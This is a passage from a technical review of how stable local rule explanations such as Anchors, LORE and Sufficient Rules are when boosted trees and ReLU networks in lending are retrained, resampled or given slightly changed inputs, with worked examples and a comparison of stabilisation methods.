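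Several recent experiments on retraining instability in boosted ensembles compare feature-importance rankings, not rules. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a test with 50 XGBoost models, each fitted with the same seed to a different random 80% of the records. The average Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.459. If there are no ties, two models put about 73% of feature pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% for random rankings.

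By contrast, changing the random seed makes no difference if XGBoost uses every row and column for every tree. In a further test with those settings, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The paper says that XGBoost samples 80% of the rows by default, but the default is to use all of them. A lender who keeps the default settings can therefore rule out the seed, but not the data, as a cause of retraining instability.

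When training uses sampling, models with different seeds can perform almost equally well. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), 100 XGBoost models of credit card default differed only in their seeds. Their KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative shares of good and bad customers across the scores, ranged only from 41.3% to 43.6%. A difference this small gives a lender little reason to prefer one model, and hence its explanations, over another.

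The most important features seem to change less than the rest when a model is retrained. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares 190 pairs of refitted models on a table with 47 features. For histogram-based boosted trees, the sets of the five most important features had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.80, compared with 0.38 for a neural network. An average of 0.80 would result if 40% of pairs agreed on all five features and the others differed in one. Over all 47 features, the rank correlation for the tree ensembles was between 0.76 and 0.79, because the many unimportant features changed rank between refits. Short rules built on a boosted model's most important features may therefore change less after a refit than long ones, but this is an inference, since the rankings describe the whole model and a rule describes one case.

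An explanation that depends on the trees' structure can change when the model is refitted, even if the new model computes the same function. Filom and colleagues construct two trees that give identical outputs for every input, but one tests feature X₂ first and the other tests X₁ first. The two first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria, so training could plausibly produce either tree. For at least 27% of cases, the version of SHAP that uses a tree's internal structure ranks the two features in one order for the first tree and the opposite order for the second.

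Rules read off the paths would change too. For the 34% of cases with X₂ below zero, the first tree gives a rule with a single condition on X₂, while the second adds an unnecessary condition on X₁. The sufficient reasons for any case are the same in both trees because they depend only on the function the trees compute.

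## ReLU networks: linear regions and slanted boundaries

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, as a boosted ensemble does, but its score varies within each region and the borders between regions slant across several features. Each region yields an exact rule, which is usually far too long to use. A short rule made of one-feature conditions can only approximate a slanted border, and often several different approximations are about equally good.

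### From active units to a linear region

A hidden unit is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive if it outputs zero. Take a network with two hidden layers, and let W₁, W₂ and w₃ be the weights of the two layers and of the final sum, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the constants. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

score(x) = w₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

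As long as the same units stay active, D₁ and D₂ are fixed, and multiplying out gives

score(x) = a·x + c, where a = w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

So the network reduces to one linear function with a single weight per feature. Each hidden unit's sum is also linear, and for unit j it is aⱼ·x + cⱼ. The unit is active when this sum is above zero, so every hidden unit contributes one linear inequality. The cases that satisfy all of these inequalities form the linear region, which is a polytope, a shape with flat sides called facets.

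*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this derivation in a method called OpenBox, which explains a prediction with the weights a and the inequalities that bound the region. For a network with N hidden units, we can combine these into one rule with N + 1 conditions, namely the N inequalities and a·x + c > 0 for the predicted class. This rule has a precision of 1 under every distribution, because the network's score inside the region is exactly a·x + c.

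### A network with two units

Suppose a lender's network has two hidden units, A and B, and outputs "deny" when the score is above zero:

A = 2 − 0.001 × income − 0.04 × age

B = 1.5 − 0.001 × income − 0.02 × age

score = max(0, A) + max(0, B) − 0.2

It has four linear regions:

| Active units | income + 40 × age | income + 20 × age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | below 2,000 | below 1,500 | 3.3 − 0.002 × income − 0.06 × age |
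| A only | below 2,000 | at least 1,500 | 1.8 − 0.001 × income − 0.04 × age |
| B only | at least 2,000 | below 1,500 | 1.3 − 0.001 × income − 0.02 × age |
| none | at least 2,000 | at least 1,500 | −0.2 |

For the 22-year-old with an income of 800, A is 0.32 and B is 0.26, so both units are active and the score is 0.38. The exact rule is

income + 40 × age < 2,000 and income + 20 × age < 1,500 and income + 30 × age < 1,650 → deny

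For adults, the middle condition follows from the last one and can go. Chu and colleagues also remove redundant inequalities.

Now take a 40-year-old with an income of 390. Both units are again active, so the rule is the same. If the applicant corrects the income to 410, unit A switches off and the rule becomes

income + 40 × age ≥ 2,000 and income + 20 × age < 1,300 → deny

No applicant can satisfy both the old rule and the new one. But the score has only fallen from 0.12 to 0.09, and the network still outputs "deny".

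The score is continuous at the facet, but its gradient jumps, meaning the rate at which the score changes with each feature. At an income of exactly 400, unit A's sum is zero, so the formulas on both sides give 0.1. Below 400, another 100 of income lowers the score by 0.2, and above 400 it lowers the score by 0.1. The effect of one more year of age also falls, from 0.06 to 0.02.

A feature can even drop out of the linear function at a facet. In an example network from *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024), one unit computes x₂ − x₁ and another x₁ + x₂ − 4, and the network subtracts the second from the first. Where both are active, the result is 4 − 2x₁, so x₂ cancels out. Where only the first is active, x₂ has a weight of 1. The point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 lies on the facet between these regions, and the predicted class is the same on both sides. Zero is the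 correct weight for x₂ where both units are active, since small changes to x₂ don't affect the score there. Lim and colleagues nonetheless consider explanations based on all active units inconsistent, because they add the units' opposing contributions together, and explain predictions with selected units instead.

An exact rule can also mislead someone who reads it as advice. For the 40-year-old with an income of 390, the condition "income + 30 × age < 1,650" implies that an income of 450 would be enough for approval. The actual threshold is 500, because the score falls more slowly once unit A is off. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe the general problem for image classifiers. If the nearest part of the decision boundary lies outside the input's region, the gradient may describe a boundary the network doesn't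 have.

### Why the exact rule is impractical

For the plain network in *OmniTabBench*, which has 512 hidden units, an exact rule on 20 features would have up to 513 conditions and 10,260 weights. Removing redundant conditions shortens the rule, but a bounded region in 20 dimensions has at least 21 facets, so at least 21 conditions remain. Each condition typically limits a weighted sum of all the features, so it doesn't give an applicant a limit on income or age alone. The rule also changes whenever the applicant's feature values cross a facet.

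Chu and colleagues measured how often two similar cases fall into different regions. They trained two networks with ten hidden units each, one to distinguish pictures of ankle boots from bags and the other coats from pullovers. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns of activity, but only 78 occurred in the first network and 23 in the second. For 600 test images per network, they compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. Even in networks this small, the weights pointed in exactly the same direction for only about half of the images. Because the neighbours were different pictures, this doesn't measure the effect of a small correction to one input.

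### How many regions there are and how close the facets lie

N hidden units have 2ᴺ conceivable patterns of activity, and specially constructed deep networks can have a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that typical networks have far fewer regions before training, when their weights are random. The average number of regions along a line segment is then proportional to the segment's length times the number of hidden units, however the units are divided into layers. A unit adds many regions only if its sum crosses zero many times along the line, which requires very large or carefully coordinated weights.

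In networks trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a line through the origin and a training image initially crossed about as many regions as the network had hidden units. The number of regions crossed fell slightly early in training and then rose, but it never came close to exponential growth.

For input instability, the distance to the nearest facet matters more than the total number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick give an exact formula:

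distance(x) = the smallest value of |sⱼ(x)| / ‖∇sⱼ(x)‖ over all hidden units j

Here sⱼ is the unit's sum before the ReLU and ∇sⱼ is its gradient. In the two-unit network, suppose the standard deviation is 600 for income and 10 for age, and measure distances in standard deviations. The 22-year-old is 0.44 from unit A's facet and 0.41 from unit B's, but only 0.28 from the decision boundary. The 40-year-old with an income of 390 is 0.014 from unit A's facet and 0.17 from the decision boundary, so a tiny correction to the inputs can change the exact rule without changing the prediction.

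Facets lie closer together in larger networks. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, before training, the average distance from a random point to the nearest facet is at least a constant divided by N, the number of hidden units. In networks trained on MNIST, the average distance over 10,000 random points stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. Distances for individual points varied by many orders of magnitude, so some points were extremely close to a facet.

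Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend the count from lines to whole spaces. For n inputs and N ≥ n hidden units, the average number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(T × N)ⁿ / n!

where T is a constant that depends on the typical size of the gradients and on how the constants in the units are distributed. This limit also doesn't depend on depth. It counts activation regions, each with its own pattern of active units. Neighbouring activation regions can share a linear function, for example when a whole layer is inactive, so there are never more linear regions than activation regions. In planes through MNIST images, the count began near N²/2 and changed little during training. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of these experiments suggest that shallow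 networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

Hanin and Rolnick also give an informal argument that the average number of regions over the whole space is at most Nⁿ/n!. For ten features and 512 hidden units, this bound is about 3 × 10²⁰, compared with 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, conceivable patterns. The bound is still far larger than the number of records in any table. If the distances measured on MNIST also applied to a table, the nearest facet would on average be 0.0008 to 0.003 away, and most corrections to a record would cross at least one facet. But these measurements come from images, and the theorems don't guarantee that the constants stay small during training.

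### Which facets affect Anchors and LORE

Because Anchors and LORE use only predicted classes, a facet affects their rules only if it bends the decision boundary within the area they sample.

In the two-unit network, the boundary for adults consists of two straight pieces:

income = 1,650 − 30 × age, up to the age of 35

income = 1,300 − 20 × age, from the age of 35

The decision boundary bends at age 35 and an income of 600, where it meets unit A's facet. An explainer that samples only people aged 36 to 50 around the 40-year-old finds a single straight boundary. Unit A's facet has no effect on the labels in that sample, although the applicant crossed it when the income changed from 390 to 410. If the explainer also samples 22-year-olds, the bend matters. Extending the older applicants' line to age 22 would give an income limit of 860, but the network denies 22-year-olds with incomes up to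 990.

The number of regions is therefore a poor predictor of how stable Anchors or LORE will be, just as the number of cells is for boosted trees. A network can have very many facets and still have an almost straight decision boundary, and even a perfectly straight boundary can make short rules unstable.

### Short rules for a slanted boundary

Suppose a model outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and the cases are spread uniformly over the unit square. A ReLU network can represent this model with one unit, using the score max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1. The unit is active everywhere in the square except at the corner (0, 0), so no facet separates any two cases. The condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 is an exact rule for every "yes", but a local decision rule usually consists of conditions on single features, which can only describe rectangles.

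Given x₁, the probability that x₂ is large enough for a "yes" is x₁ itself. The rule "x₁ ≥ t" therefore has a precision of

(1 + t)/2

which reaches 0.9 at t = 0.8. By symmetry, the same is true of "x₂ ≥ 0.8". With a precision threshold of 0.9, these are the one-condition rules with the largest coverage, 20% each.

At the point (0.82, 0.79), only "x₁ ≥ 0.8" applies, and at (0.79, 0.82), only "x₂ ≥ 0.8" does. An explainer that looks for the shortest rule therefore has to switch features between these points, and the two rules have a Jaccard coefficient of 0. The points are 0.04 apart, and the decision boundary is about ten times as far away, at 0.43. The switch doesn't involve sampling noise, a nearby boundary or a change of linear region.

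A rule with two conditions can avoid the switch. If both features have to be at least t, with t below 0.5, the precision is

1 − (1 − 2t)² / (2(1 − t)²)

because the cases wrongly included form a triangle with sides of 1 − 2t in one corner of the rectangle. This reaches 0.9 at t ≈ 0.356. The rule "x₁ ≥ 0.356 and x₂ ≥ 0.356" is true of both points and covers 41% of cases, about twice as many as either short rule. No other rule made of one-feature conditions has a larger coverage at this precision. An explainer that maximises coverage and can choose its thresholds freely would thus give both points the same rule, so it is the preference for short rules that causes the switch.

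Of the cases with the output "yes", 56% satisfy exactly one of the two short rules, and 36% satisfy neither and need a rule with at least two conditions. The other 8% satisfy both, so an explainer that breaks ties at random can return either rule on each run.

Fixed bins can turn the same symmetry into re-run instability. With quartile bins, the edges are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so (0.82, 0.79) and (0.79, 0.82) share their bins and present Anchors with the same problem. At a precision threshold of 0.9, two rules tie for the largest coverage:

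x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.25 → yes

x₁ > 0.25 and x₂ > 0.5 → yes

Each has a precision of 0.917 and covers 37.5% of cases, so more samples can't show that one is better. At a precision threshold of 0.95, the best rule is "x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5", which has no exceptions and covers 25% of cases. But a search with a beam width of 1 will usually start with "x₁ > 0.75" or "x₂ > 0.75", which are as precise as each other, and it can't reach the best rule from either.

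### What boosted trees and networks have in common

A boosted ensemble trained on the same data would approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of small steps. Nearly all comparison cases would get the same labels as before, so Anchors and LORE would have almost the same choice between x₁ and x₂. This instability comes from the relationship between the features and the label, so it affects explanations of both kinds of model.

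ReLU networks and trees also divide the input space in partly similar ways. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that the pattern of active units can be written as a path through a decision tree in which each test uses a weighted sum of features instead of a single feature. M units can represent such a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, compare the pieces of a network's input space to shards and the pieces of a tree's to boxes.

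This difference in shape affects how the explanations change. In an ensemble, changing an applicant's income can only flip tests on income. In a fully connected network, it typically shifts the sum of every first-layer unit and, through them, the sums in later layers, so it can push the applicant across facets that also depend on age, debts and other features. An ensemble's score can jump when the applicant crosses a threshold, so a very small correction to the applicant's data can move the score from well above the cut-off to well below it. A network's score changes continuously, so it would have to be very steep for such a small correction to have the same effect.

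Slanted boundaries also make exact rules longer. A tree needs only one test to deny everyone with an income of at most 900. A trained network rarely gives all other features a weight of exactly zero, so its boundary will usually tilt slightly, and the income limit will depend a little on features such as age. A rule with a precision of 0.95 can leave out this slight dependence, but an exact rule has to account for it. This may partly explain why the sufficient reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found in 2026 were, on average, more than twice as long for their networks as for XGBoost. The two models also differed in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slanted boundaries.

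### Retraining a network

Because its starting weights are random, a network can end up with a different decision boundary when only the seed changes, unlike XGBoost at its default settings. A slight tilt of the boundary is enough to change a short rule. Suppose that after retraining, the model in the square outputs "yes" when

0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ > 1

The old and new models disagree on only 4.5% of cases, and both output "yes" at (0.82, 0.79). The shortest rule for this point under the old model was "x₁ ≥ 0.8", but its precision falls to 0.83 under the new model. To reach 0.9 with a condition on x₁ alone, the threshold would have to rise to 0.978, which excludes the point. "x₂ ≥ 0.68" has a precision of 0.9 under the new model and includes the point, so the shortest rule switches from x₁ to x₂.

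The rule with the largest coverage changes much less. It goes from "x₁ ≥ 0.356 and x₂ ≥ 0.356" to "x₁ ≥ 0.284 and x₂ ≥ 0.415", which uses the same features, and its coverage rises from 41% to 42%. A measure that compares only features would show no instability for this rule and complete instability for the shortest rule, even though the change to the model is the same in both cases.

The distance between the old and new weights is a poor guide to how much the explanations have changed. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, note that reordering the units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, as does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the boundaries between regions determine all the weights up to these two operations.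 These boundaries lie where the function's gradient jumps, so two networks that compute the same function normally have the same linear regions and the same exact rules. Two trees that compute the same function can have different path rules, as the pair of trees by Filom and colleagues shows.

In practice, a retrained network computes a somewhat different function. Meyer and colleagues measured how much this changes feature weights, using ReLU networks with five layers of 50 units. For the Adult and HELOC (loan application) datasets, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training records and retrained from scratch. For the WHO's life expectancy data, they trained first on the years before 2012 and then on the full dataset. The old and new networks started from the same random weights, so the changes don't come from different starting points.

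They explained each prediction with four methods. One was the plain gradient, which contains the weights of the linear function in the case's own region. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the case, and the other two methods were LIME and SHAP. The table shows the share of test cases for which the three most important features stayed the same and kept their signs:

| Dataset | Features | Gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | SHAP |
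|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 7% | 90% | 18% | 19% |
| WHO | 18 | 18% | 91% | 27% | 13% |
| Adult | 6 | 62% | 96% | 86% | 65% |

For plain gradient explanations, retraining on slightly noisy data changed the three leading features, or their signs, in 93% of HELOC cases. This measure is strict, because replacing even one feature counts as a complete change. On average, 51% of the three leading features stayed in the top three with the same sign. Two sets of three features picked at random from the 23 would share only 13% on average, even ignoring signs. LIME and SHAP also draw random samples, so their explanations might have changed somewhat even without retraining.

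SmoothGrad was far more stable than the plain gradient on the same networks. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because it averages over a neighbourhood. If so, much of the change in the plain gradient may come from small shifts in the facets, while the network's broader slope stays similar. Anchors and LORE would then be less affected than the 7% suggests, because they also rely on many comparison cases. But unlike an average of gradients, they have to select a few features and thresholds, and this choice can switch even when the slope barely changes, as the example in the square shows.

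The signs of the weights were more stable than their ranking. For 88% of HELOC cases, every feature that the gradient ranked in the top three for either network had the same sign in both. Retraining may therefore be more likely to replace a condition on income with one on debt than to change "income at most 900" into "income above 900". This is an inference from feature weights, as is any conclusion from the freight study that retraining changes rules for networks more than rules for boosted trees. Neither experiment compared the rules that Anchors or LORE gave for the same cases before and after refitting a network.

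## Ways to make rules more stable, and what they cost

Several methods make local decision rules much more stable, some without making the rules less precise. Which method helps depends on the cause of the instability. For example, more sampling reduces the noise between runs, but it gives no basis for choosing which of several equally good rules an applicant should get.

### Seeds, repeated runs and a stabilised LORE

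The simplest way to stop a rule from changing between runs is to reset the random generator to the same seed before each explanation. This makes the rule repeatable, but it still depends on the seed. Suppose an explainer returns rule A in 60% of runs and rule B in 40%. With a fixed seed, a loan applicant always gets the same rule, but a different seed might have produced the other one. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the one whose rules look best, so an auditor has to vary the seed to find out how much the rule depends on it.

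Running the explainer many times and reporting the most frequent rule reduces the noise. In this example, two single runs agree 52% of the time, two majority votes over 25 runs each agree 74% of the time, and two votes over 101 runs each agree 96% of the time. Each 101-run vote takes 101 times the computation of a single run. Repetition helps little when two rules are nearly tied. If the explainer returns A in 51% of runs and B in 49%, two votes over 101 runs each still agree only 51% of the time.

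Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, changed LORE to derive each rule from five neighbourhoods instead of one. The new version fits a decision tree to each neighbourhood, then merges the trees by overlaying their regions, keeping the class that they jointly predict in each region, and removing splits whose branches all lead to the same class. If the merged tree and the model predict different classes for the applicant, the procedure starts again, which happened in 0.4% of cases. The rule therefore always explains the class that the model predicted, which the original LORE didn't ensure.

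They also tested a variant without merging. Each tree relabels its own neighbourhood, and the explainer pools all the relabelled neighbours and fits one new tree to them.

Both stability measures represent each rule as a list with a 1 for every feature it uses and a 0 for every other feature. Re-run instability is the largest distance between any two of the lists from five runs on the same case. Input instability compares the case with each of its five nearest real cases, divides the change in the list by the distance between the two cases, and takes the largest result. Lower scores mean more stable rules, and both measures ignore thresholds.

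| | Original LORE | Five trees, merged | Five neighbourhoods, one new tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run instability | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Input instability | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Precision | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.998 |
| Coverage | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Conditions per rule | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

These figures are averages over many datasets, including some image and text datasets, and over neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. The experiments didn't include boosted trees. Precision and coverage are measured on the generated neighbours.

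The variant without merging reduced re-run instability by 59%, as much as the merged version, and lost no precision. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using more neighbours. Merging produces shorter and broader rules and apparently lowers precision a lot, but the published figures are inconsistent. A rule that covers 74% of the neighbours and is wrong for 23% of those would be wrong for roughly 17% of all neighbours, yet the merged tree reportedly agrees with the model on 99.2% of them. In the paper's appendix, the merged version has a precision of 0.96 to 1.00 on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, so the true loss may be much smaller.

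The clearer drawback is time. An explanation took 316 seconds on average with merging and 285 seconds without, although Guidotti and colleagues didn't try to make the software fast. At 285 seconds each, explaining 1,000 refusals one after another would take more than three days. Using more than five neighbourhoods may not improve stability, since input instability had a minimum at five.

### Sufficient Rules

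When several rules are valid, an explainer can become more stable by choosing among them consistently. Amoukou and Brunel developed Sufficient Rules, which are based on a relaxed version of a sufficient reason. For a set S of features, their method estimates

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x on S)

and looks for the smallest set for which this probability is at least 0.9. The other features vary as they do in the data, so unrealistic combinations carry little weight.

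The method computes the estimate with a random forest. Suppose S contains age and job. The applicant goes down every tree, following the matching branch at a test on age or job and both branches at any other test. The comparison cases are the training records that reach the same leaves. The estimate is the share of these records with the applicant's predicted class, averaged over the trees. To limit the search, the method considers only the ten features the forest splits on most often, which leaves 1,024 possible sets.

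The method then widens the fixed values into ranges by finding the largest box around the applicant in which the probability is at least 0.9 at every point. Anchors requires high precision only on average over the rule, so an Anchors rule can include a small group that usually gets the opposite prediction. Because the forest's estimates are constant within cells, the method can build the box by joining neighbouring cells, without bins or new random samples.

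In the experiment with 50 noisy copies of each case, Sufficient Rules gave an average of 1.5 distinct rules on COMPAS, 1.1 on NHANESI and 1.13 on Attrition, compared with between 6.83 and 14 for Anchors. It also matched or beat Anchors on precision and coverage on all three datasets. On COMPAS, its precision on unseen cases was 0.95 to Anchors' 0.92, and its coverage was 0.30 to 0.23. Its rules were shorter on average except on Attrition, where they had 1.15 conditions instead of 0.82.

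This comparison favours Sufficient Rules because the model being explained was itself a random forest, which the method also used for its estimates. Explaining a boosted ensemble or a ReLU network would first require fitting a forest to the model's predictions. Errors in that forest would affect the rules, and refitting it could change them.

Like a fixed seed, a consistent choice can also hide alternatives. The applicant with two sufficient reasons, one based on income and the other on age and job, would always get the income rule because it is shorter, and would never learn about the age and job rule.

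### Reporting every reason

An explainer can avoid this choice by combining all the sufficient reasons into one statement, called the complete reason. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, illustrate it with a small decision tree that identifies patients susceptible to a disease. Susan is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight, and the tree's output is "yes". Her age and blood type are enough to guarantee this output, and so are her age and weight. The complete reason is

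age ≥ 55 and (blood type = A or weight = over)

For the applicant with two sufficient reasons, the complete reason would be "income ≤ 900 or (age ≤ 25 and job = clerk)". For the majority vote of 21 trees, it replaces 352,716 rules with the statement that at least 11 of the 21 features are "yes". Each prediction has only one complete reason, up to logically equivalent wording, so two runs can't give different ones.

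The complete reason also gives the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter the prediction. A single condition has a count of 1. Parts joined by "and" take the smallest of their counts, and parts joined by "or" take the sum. Susan's age has a count of 1 and the part in brackets has a count of 2, so the whole reason has a count of 1, and changing only her age can change the output.

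To find complete reasons for a random forest, Ji and Darwiche turn each tree into a logical formula that is true when the tree votes for a given class. They then feed these formulas into a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that sorts its inputs. At each comparison, "or" gives the larger of two true-or-false values, and "and" gives the smaller. With eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class.

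This first step is fast. For forests of 100 trees of depth 4, it took 0.3 seconds on a dataset of speech sounds and 7.1 seconds on one of bacterial proteins. But the formulas then need another conversion before the complete reason is easy to extract, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful upper limit on how long that can take. The method also doesn't apply directly to boosted ensembles, because it counts votes, whereas boosted trees add up unequal scores.

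For many models, the complete reason would be too long to read. Amoukou and Brunel therefore summarise the sufficient reasons by giving the share that contain each feature. In the majority vote, each feature appears in 11/21, or 52%, of the reasons. If one feature falls below its threshold, its share drops to zero and the other features' shares rise to 55%. The summary changes only a little, although more than half of the original rules have become invalid.

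However, the percentages don't show which features work together. Income, age and job each appear in one of the applicant's two sufficient reasons, so each has a share of 50%. The applicant can't tell from these shares that a low income is enough for a refusal by itself. The summary is also no longer a rule, so nobody can use it to check whether another applicant falls under the same explanation.

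### One surrogate for the whole dataset

LORE fits a new tree for every applicant, so two similar applicants can get rules from very different trees. The single tree that Piaggesi and colleagues fitted to the whole dataset avoids this. They also tried two versions that first replace the original features with learned combinations of them. In the linear encoding, each new feature is a weighted sum of original features, with the same weights for every case, while ILLUME uses a neural network to compute separate weights for each case. Both encodings are trained to keep cases close together if they have similar features or similar predictions, and ILLUME's training also penalises weights that change quickly between nearby cases.

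They measure faithfulness as a rank correlation over all pairs of cases:

faithfulness = correlation of (distance between the two rules) with (difference between the two predicted probabilities)

A value of 1 means that the further apart two predictions are, the more their rules differ. Robustness is the worst-neighbour score for the same boosted trees as before.

| | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
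| ILLUME | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| Linear encoding | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| Single tree, original features | 0.439 | 0.605 |
| Anchors | 0.221 | 0.600 |
| LORE | 0.225 | 0.500 |

The single tree on the original features was already more robust than Anchors and LORE, and it was no less faithful. Without the penalty on changing weights, ILLUME's robustness fell to 0.440, the same as the single tree's, so its advantage in robustness seems to come from that penalty.

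The encodings have a cost that neither measure captures. A condition on a weighted sum has to become a set of conditions on single features before it is a readable rule. For each feature, the explainer calculates how far that feature could move by itself before the original condition fails. Take again the model that outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and suppose that the encoding has found this sum. At (0.82, 0.79), the sum is 1.61, so either feature could fall by 0.61. The rule becomes

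x₁ ≥ 0.21 and x₂ ≥ 0.18 → yes

At (0.79, 0.82), the two thresholds only swap, so the rule is very stable. But the rule also covers points where both features are low, such as (0.3, 0.3), where the model outputs "no". If cases are spread evenly over the square, the rule's precision is only 0.71.

ILLUME also borrows rules. When its tree and the model disagree about a case, it uses the rule of the nearest case with the same predicted class on which they agree. The borrowed rule may not be true of the case being explained, and borrowing from neighbours may raise the robustness score. In tests on artificial models whose true rules were known, ILLUME's tree was only 70% to 74% accurate, so it may have borrowed often. The closeness of its rules to the true ones fell from 0.53 with four features to 0.17 with 64 features, of which 48 were irrelevant.

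### Smoothing the model

Averaging a model's predictions over slightly altered copies of the input can smooth an output that jumps at many thresholds. Jobson (2022), in *Want robust explanations?*, did this for a random forest trained on Boston house prices. For each prediction, he averaged the forest's output over 100 copies of the input with random noise added to every feature, then explained the averaged model with LIME.

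In a preliminary experiment on one dataset, smoothing made LIME's feature weights about 6% more stable. The average of the largest local changes in the weights, relative to the distance between inputs, fell from 2.78 to 2.60. The experiment measured only feature weights, so it doesn't show how much smoothing would stabilize rules.

Smoothing greatly reduces the jump at a single threshold. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the input moves by 0.01 across a threshold. Without smoothing, the tree's output changes by the full height of the step. With an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, it changes by only about 4% of that height. But near the threshold, an average over 100 copies has a standard error of about 5% of the height, so drawing fresh noise for every prediction can change the output more than the move does. Reusing the same noise avoids this problem,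 but each prediction still takes 100 queries to the original model.

The averaged model can also disagree with the one in use. A model that refuses loans to applicants with incomes of at most 900, except those between 640 and 645, would approve an applicant who earns 642. Averaging over a wider range of incomes would remove this exception, so the explainer would give a reason for a refusal that never happened. The lender would have to either use the averaged model for its decisions or discard explanations whenever the two models disagree.

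Training a smoother model from the start avoids the mismatch. The robust training that Chen and colleagues tested increased the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary. On average, an input can then change more before its prediction changes, but the rule may still change within that distance.

Smoothing also doesn't remove some causes of instability. For the model with the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, adding the same amount of noise to both features doesn't move the boundary, so an explainer that looks for the shortest rule would still switch between x₁ and x₂.

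### A stable rule set as the model

A lender could also replace the complex model with a small set of rules chosen partly for their stability. There is then no gap between the explanation and the model, because the rules compute the prediction. Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, starts with about 1,000 candidate rules from a random forest and records how often each one appears when trees are fitted to resampled data. The method then selects up to 15 rules by solving

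minimise the training error, subject to Σ πᵢzᵢ ≥ ε and Σ zᵢ ≤ 15

Here zᵢ is 1 if rule i is selected and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the share of fits in which the rule appears. Raising ε forces the selection toward rules that appear in more fits. The prediction is a weighted sum over the selected rules that the case satisfies.

This approach addresses retraining instability directly. Liu refitted the rule sets in ten-fold cross-validation on about 30 regression datasets and measured their overlap with the Dice coefficient, counting only rules that matched completely. A high-stability setting of MOSS was 190% more stable than FIRE, the most accurate of the competing methods, but its R² (the share of variation explained) was 2% lower. On 24 datasets, MOSS was about as stable as SIRUS, which selects rules only for stability, and had a 10% higher R² on average.

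On a dataset of galaxy measurements, each method selected nine rules from each of five training samples. SIRUS had two rules that appeared in all five sets, and its average R² was 0.74. RuleFit, which selects rules only for accuracy, had no rules in common across the five sets and an R² of 0.85. MOSS had four and an R² of 0.83.

The tests were fairly mild, because any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their records. They also compared the method with other small rule sets, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using it in place of a large boosted ensemble. Since several rules contribute to each prediction, the explanation for one applicant is a list of weighted rules instead of a single conjunction.

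### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Empty rules can be perfectly stable and still score well on the faithfulness measure that Piaggesi and colleagues use. Suppose an explainer gives every refused applicant the rule "age ≤ 120" and every approved one the rule "income ≤ 10 million". Its robustness is 1, and if the predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, its faithfulness is about 0.72, higher than for any method in their table. The encodings' better scores are therefore weak evidence that their rules are more accurate. Judging accuracy also requires precision and coverage.

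The precision results still suggest that much of the instability was avoidable. On COMPAS, Sufficient Rules were more stable than Anchors and had higher precision and coverage. LORE with five pooled neighbourhoods was more stable than the original LORE, with slightly higher precision and almost the same coverage. Both results show that rules can be made more stable without becoming less accurate, though neither involved boosted trees.

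MOSS shows that, for a given number of rules, each level of stability has a best possible accuracy, and beyond some point more stability means less accuracy. A method that falls short of this limit can still improve both at once. Liu also found that near the most stable end, giving up a little stability sharply reduced the training error.

Local decision rules have a limit of this kind because each condition tests only one feature. In the model with the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, "yes" cases lie close to the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). A single rule that covers all of them has to cover the whole square, and its precision is 0.5. For higher precision, an explainer has to use several rules, each covering a smaller box, and two similar cases on either side of a box's edge may then get different rules. Better sampling and more consistent choices can reduce these switches but can't eliminate them.

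## What an unstable rule shows about the model's reasoning

An unstable local decision rule can still correctly describe which applicants a model refuses, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model reached a refusal or what the applicant could have done to avoid it.

### Three claims that people base on a rule

People use a rule such as "income ≤ 900 and job = clerk → deny" to support three claims:

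- The model refuses other applicants who meet the conditions.
- The model relied on income and job when it refused this applicant.
- A different income or job would have led to approval.

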